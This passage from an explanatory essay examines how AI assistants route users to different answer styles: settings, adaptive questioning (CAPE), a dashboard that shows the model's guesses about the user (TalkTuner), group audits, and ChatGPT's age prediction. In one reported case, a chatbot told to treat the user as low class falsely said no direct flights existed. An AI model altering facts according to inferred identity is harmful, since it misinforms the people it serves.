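It also matters whether the user can correct the guess, since doing so limits the harm and lets the user show who they are. This option helps the accountant more than the patient, because a "more detail" button is useful only to someone who has a reason to press it.

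Giving users a say addresses the Ramadan user's complaint most directly. It would also answer Jin and colleagues' question about consent, and Enoch and Spectre could see asking users as a way to gather evidence before acting. But a patient who chooses a "simple" setting agrees to simpler answers, not necessarily to missing warnings, and so could still have a complaint.

Finally, guesses based on people's choices are usually easier to defend than guesses based on their ancestry. Eidelson would let a router use both, as long as ancestry doesn't displace evidence of choice, and Moreau finds burdens easier to justify when they result from our own choices. The distinction isn't always sharp, because many people inherit a religion or dialect from their parents and then make it their own. It is clearer for the accountant, who knows financial terms from years of chosen work but needs the English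 word for one of them mostly because of where they grew up.

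## What can a developer do besides guess, and what does it cost?

A developer who doesn't want to rely on guesses can let users choose a version, ask them questions, show them the guess so they can correct it, wait for more evidence, or give everyone the same model. These options differ in how many mistakes they prevent, how much work they give users, and who gets the wrong answers.

As before, suppose that 400 of 1,000 users want the guided model and 600 want the brief one, and that half of the first group and 20% of the second ask for a definition in their first message. Suppose also that one in five users who want the guided model would find and use a setting, that people describe their own preference correctly 90% of the time, and that half of misrouted users would correct a guess they could see.

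| Option | Guided types with the wrong model | Brief types with the wrong model | Work for users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brief model for everyone | 400 | 0 | None |
| Guess from one message | 200 | 120 | None |
| Setting, with brief as the default | 320 | 0 | 80 change the setting |
| Ask everyone | 40 | 60 | 1,000 answer a question |
| Ask only users who request a definition | 220 | 12 | 320 answer a question |
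| Guess, show it and accept corrections | 100 | 60 | 160 correct the guess |

The setting leaves 320 people with the wrong model, as many as the guess does, but all of them are guided types. If guided types are mostly novices, they may also be the people least likely to look for a setting. Torney and Radesky observe in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* that parental controls don't help most families because people don't understand or adopt them. Still, a setting requires no inference about anyone, so the user who asked about Ramadan would have nothing to object to.

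Asking everyone prevents the most mistakes, but it interrupts 1,000 people to keep 220 from getting the wrong model. Questions are more useful when the router's guess is less certain. Among users who request a definition, it takes 3.6 questions to prevent one mistake, compared with 5.2 among the rest.

### Asking a few good questions

Users have preferences about more than length, so an assistant also has to decide what to ask about. Bose, Li and colleagues (2026) built a system called CAPE to make that decision, which they describe in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*.

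1. CAPE first learns from complete profiles of earlier users which preferences tend to go together.
2. It asks a new user about the preference whose answer should reveal the most about the others.
3. It updates its estimates with Bayes' rule and picks the next question, up to a total of five.
4. It predicts the user's whole profile, including preferences it never asked about, and a separate language model writes an answer to fit.

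In one example, a user who strongly rejects a conversational tone is next asked about formal definitions, while a user who wants that tone is asked about humor.

Bose and colleagues tested CAPE on simulated users who volunteered nothing. Each user cared about only two to four of the 15 or so preferences CAPE could ask about. In the table, a generic answer scores 0% and an answer written with full knowledge of the user's preferences scores 100%.

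| Method | Questions | Medicine | Mathematics | Social reasoning | Common sense | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reinforcement learning | 5 | 71.4% | 76.2% | 71.3% | 55.2% | 68.5% |
| Average preferences | 0 | 73.2% | 74.3% | 82.1% | 72.4% | 75.5% |
| CAPE | 5 | 77.4% | 80.1% | 87.3% | 78.2% | 80.8% |

The reinforcement learning system learned what to ask by trial and error and was rewarded only for the final answer. It tended to settle on a fixed list of questions, and in mathematics it asked everyone the same ones regardless of their replies. To do as well as CAPE, it needed 2.5 times as many questions in mathematics and seven times as many in medicine. On the other two tests, it did worse after 15 questions than CAPE did after one.

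The middle row, writing for the average user, may matter more to a developer. It requires no questions, beat reinforcement learning on three of the four tests, and came within about 5 points of CAPE. A gain of about 5 points isn't worth answering five questions for someone who wants to know what "amortization" means, but it might be for someone starting a long course of study. People with unusual preferences probably gain more than the average user does from answering the questions.

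Bad questions can also make answers worse. Bose and colleagues cite an earlier finding that when leading models tried to ask users about their preferences, 29% of the attempts produced answers that fit the user worse than a generic answer.

CAPE still generalizes about people, because it infers a user's unstated preferences from those of similar users. But it starts from what the user has said about their own tastes, which is easier to defend than starting from their spelling or dialect. Bose and colleagues warn that the patterns it learns could still carry social biases, and they recommend letting users correct what such a system infers.

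### Showing users the guess

A chatbot's account of its own reasons is unreliable, so asking it what it has assumed about you doesn't work well. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, tried reading the assumptions from the model's internal activity instead. Their prototype, TalkTuner, displays the chatbot's estimates of the user's age, gender, education and social class beside the conversation, with a confidence level for each. Each estimate starts as "unknown" and changes as evidence comes in.

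To build it, they generated 13,900 artificial conversations with users of known types and trained simple classifiers to recognize each trait from the internal activity of Llama 2, now a very old model. Users can also override a guess. If someone sets their gender to male, the system shifts the model's internal activity in the direction associated with male users and regenerates the answer. In tests with 30 questions per trait, GPT-4 correctly matched pairs of answers to their settings at least 93% of the time.

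The controls showed that a guess about the user's class could change the facts in the chatbot's answers as well as their tone. The chatbot had suggested both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but when the researchers set the user's class to low, it answered that there were no direct flights.

Nineteen people tried the dashboard. They generally liked seeing the model's assumptions, which helped them notice biased behavior and made them feel more in control. But 16 of them were students or researchers, and most had a background in science or technology, so they were probably more willing than most people to monitor a panel of percentages.

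A dashboard is also limited by the accuracy of its guesses and the categories it offers. The classifiers were 94–98% accurate on artificial conversations, but similar ones that Neplenbroek and colleagues trained on real conversations had low accuracy. Chen and colleagues had to drop "non-binary" because it was confused with sexual orientation in their artificial data, so a non-binary user could reject both remaining labels but not choose the right one.

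A preference router could avoid some of this by showing users the preference itself, such as "You seem to like step-by-step explanations". That is less intrusive than a label for someone's class or religion, and the accountant could correct it immediately. It wouldn't help the patient who never learned about the risk to their kidneys unless the message also made clear that a simpler answer might leave things out.

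### Waiting, or giving everyone a compromise

A router can also use a general-purpose model until there is enough evidence of the user's type. In the example, suppose it waits until one type is at least 75% likely. After two messages, 484 of the 1,000 users have the right model, 124 have the wrong one and 392 still have the general-purpose model. If the router had picked the more likely type for each user, 316 would have the wrong model.

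The drawback of waiting is that everyone gets the general-purpose model for the first message, and most conversations end after that message. Those conversations would not be personalized at all unless the system kept evidence from earlier ones.

Waiting for a high probability also doesn't protect users of rare types, because when one type is much more common, the prior alone can exceed the router's threshold before the user writes anything. To prevent this, the developer could also require some evidence from the user's own messages.

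A developer can avoid sorting users by giving everyone the same compromise model. Since guessing from one message misroutes 32% of users, a compromise is better if users lose, on average, less than 32% of what they would lose by getting the wrong model. In the tutoring experiment described earlier, students who wanted explanations lost 21% as much with the original model as they did when misrouted, while those who wanted questions lost 67% as much. A compromise can therefore favor one type of user over another, though a developer can train it to limit how much the worst-served type loses.

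### Checking whether any group is worse off

With any of these options, a developer should check that no group is worse off with personalization than without it. *When Personalization Harms* recommends making this comparison routinely and publishing the results in the model's documentation. For a router, the developer could randomly assign some users to the routed system and others to the single model it would replace, then compare the two systems' results within each group.

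Monteiro Paes, Long and colleagues, in *On the Epistemic Limits of Personalized Prediction*, summarize such an audit in one number:

benefit of personalization = smallest value, across all groups, of (error rate without personalization − error rate with it)

If the result is negative, at least one group is worse off. They illustrate this with a standard dataset of US adults, divided into eight groups by sex, race and immigration status. Giving the model these attributes reduced its overall error rate on new data from 19.5% to 19.3%. But the error rate rose in six of the eight groups, and for one group of nonwhite men it went from 21.6% to 24.4%. The overall rate improved mainly because the error rate fell by 0.4 points in the largest group, which has 60% of the people. Two of the six groups had appeared to benefit in the training data, so the audit needs fresh data.

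A router can pass this test and still make some users worse off. The earlier router that used membership of groups A and B would pass when compared with the router that ignored it, although it made the guided types in group A worse off. To find such losses, the developer has to split each group by what its members want.

For the same reason, *When Personalization Harms* recommends that developers who tell people how much their group gains from personalization also tell them how much it changed their own result and how well the sample represented people like them.

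The developer should repeat the comparison with accuracy, missing warnings and refusals as the outcomes, because a group can end up better matched but less well informed, as group A did in the mortgage example. The test only compares the two systems, so it can't detect a group that both serve badly.

### Why small groups are hard to audit

Suppose routing raises the share of a group's users who get a poor answer from 32% to 33%. The developer would need about 34,000 members of the group on each system to have an 80% chance of detecting this increase at the usual 5% significance level. With 500 on each, the increase would have to be about 8 points for the developer to have the same chance of detecting it. Showing the same people both answers would reduce the number of people needed, but small groups would still be the hardest to check.

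Dividing users more finely makes this worse, since each extra yes-or-no attribute doubles the number of groups. Even if personalization made no difference to anyone, about half the groups would look slightly worse off by chance.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that no statistical test can avoid this problem without further assumptions about the data. Suppose an auditor has data on 50,000 people and wants to distinguish a model that harms some group from one that improves accuracy by at least 1 point for every group. The auditor can divide people by at most three yes-or-no attributes, which make eight groups. With a fourth, any test could be wrong more than half the time in the worst case. With 19 attributes there are about 524,000 groups, and even data on all 8 billion people in the world wouldn't be enough.

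These are worst-case limits for models that receive people's attributes directly, and real data may be easier to work with. But the calculation also assumes that groups are the same size and that the developer knows who belongs to each, and neither is usually true for a router. An audit may therefore find no harm to a small group only because the group was too small for the audit to detect any. If the developer can't collect more data, it would be more honest to report the range of possible gains and losses than to report that the group passed.

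### How ChatGPT guesses age

ChatGPT's age prediction, which sorts accounts by age rather than preference, combines several of these options. OpenAI began rolling it out on January 20, 2026. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the signals include account age, the times of day a user is active, patterns of use over time and the user's stated age. The current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics users talk about. The prediction can change over time and can override the date of birth a user gave.

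If the system estimates that someone is under 18, it puts the account into ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI launched in August 2026. ChatGPT for Teens reduces content such as graphic violence, dangerous viral challenges, sexual or violent roleplay, and extreme beauty standards. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), it also steers students to work through their homework step by step and reminds them to take breaks. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes it as a set of settings, prompts, classifiers and interface features; it isn't a separate model.

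OpenAI says it defaults to the safer version when it isn't confident about someone's age. This follows the earlier rule for weighing errors. If treating a child as an adult is nine times as bad as treating an adult as a child, the system should apply the teen protections whenever the chance that the user is a child exceeds 10%.

A user whose account moves from the adult version to the teen version gets an email and a prompt to verify their age. Persona, an outside company, checks a live selfie or a government ID, and in Italy it may ask for both. Persona deletes the selfie and ID within seven days and sends OpenAI only a date of birth or an age estimate. Once it has that, OpenAI stops predicting the user's age. Any user can see their age category in the settings and object by email to the use of their data.

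In January, OpenAI promised that misclassified users would "always have a fast, simple way to confirm their age". According to its help page, OpenAI still offers verification to adults when a new prediction moves them into the teen version, but availability otherwise varies by account.

### Errors in both directions

OpenAI's announcements and help page give no error rates. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the system at one point classified minors as adults about 12% of the time. OpenAI told the Journal that its system performed to industry standards and that no such system would ever be foolproof.

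That figure covers only the teenagers the system misses, not the adults it wrongly flags. Suppose ChatGPT has 100 million teenage users and 900 million adult ones, roughly in line with published figures. If the system relied on prediction alone, missed 12% of the teenagers and wrongly flagged 5% of the adults, it would flag 88 million teenagers and 45 million adults. A third of the people in the teen version would be adults. The 5% is invented, but it shows why the missing error rate for adults matters.

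TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that some adults were stuck in the teen version, and that many objected less to the extra step than to handing over personal details because a chatbot had misjudged them. Built In's *Can ChatGPT Guess Your Age?* notes that minors can also be mistaken for adults, since teenagers can learn to write like adults and a child who uses a parent's account may inherit the parent's adult profile.

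Common Sense Media, which campaigns for child safety online, tested whether the system would detect a child. Its testers registered several accounts as 19-year-olds and sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days about puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. They also wrote that they were 13. ChatGPT's replies acknowledged that age, but the system moved none of the accounts to the teen version.

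A week may be too short for a system that looks at long-term patterns, and the system may have given heavy weight to the stated age of 19. But a real 13-year-old would also have spent that week without the protections, which doesn't fit well with a policy of choosing the safer version when in doubt. Fowler (2026) argues in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* that OpenAI should detect teenagers much faster or require stronger age checks.

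Common Sense Media also compared answers to teenagers before and after the launch, much as a group audit would. On 201 mental-health prompts that psychiatrists thought called for a crisis resource, the share of answers that named a crisis hotline fell from 33% to 23%, while the share that encouraged the user to talk to a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%. On a wider set of mental-health prompts, answers became about half as long, but their reading level rose from about eighth grade to tenth. The underlying model may have changed between the two rounds, so the teen version isn't necessarily the cause, but a version designed for a group can be worse for that group in some ways.

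### Why age is different from style

Age prediction has a justification that a style router lacks, because a mistake can expose a child to serious harm. An adult who gets the teen version loses access to some content, usually until they verify their age. Chatbot developers also need some form of age check to comply with laws such as Britain's Online Safety Act and California's SB 243, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *AI Chatbots’ Coming Age-Verification Headache*.

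Asking is also less reliable for age than for style. A 14-year-old who wants the adult version has a reason to lie, so OpenAI can't just accept what users say, whereas someone who wants shorter answers has no reason to ask for longer ones. Developers can check age against a document, but the best evidence of how someone likes mortgages explained is usually what that person tells them.

Age restrictions are temporary too. Everyone is under 18 at some point, so treating minors differently doesn't permanently disadvantage one group of people, whereas a router that gives worse answers to non-native speakers could disadvantage them for life.

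A style router could still copy some of the system's features by showing users their category, telling them when it changes, and no longer guessing once they have corrected it. It wouldn't need the identity check, since the accountant's word should be enough. There is also no obvious "safer" style to use as a default, but keeping important warnings in every version would limit the harm from a wrong guess.

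OpenAI lets teenagers in ChatGPT for Teens choose the chatbot's style and adjust its warmth and enthusiasm, as Torney and Radesky point out. They worry that a warm, customized voice could have real emotional pull for a teenager, so even a style that users choose may need limits.
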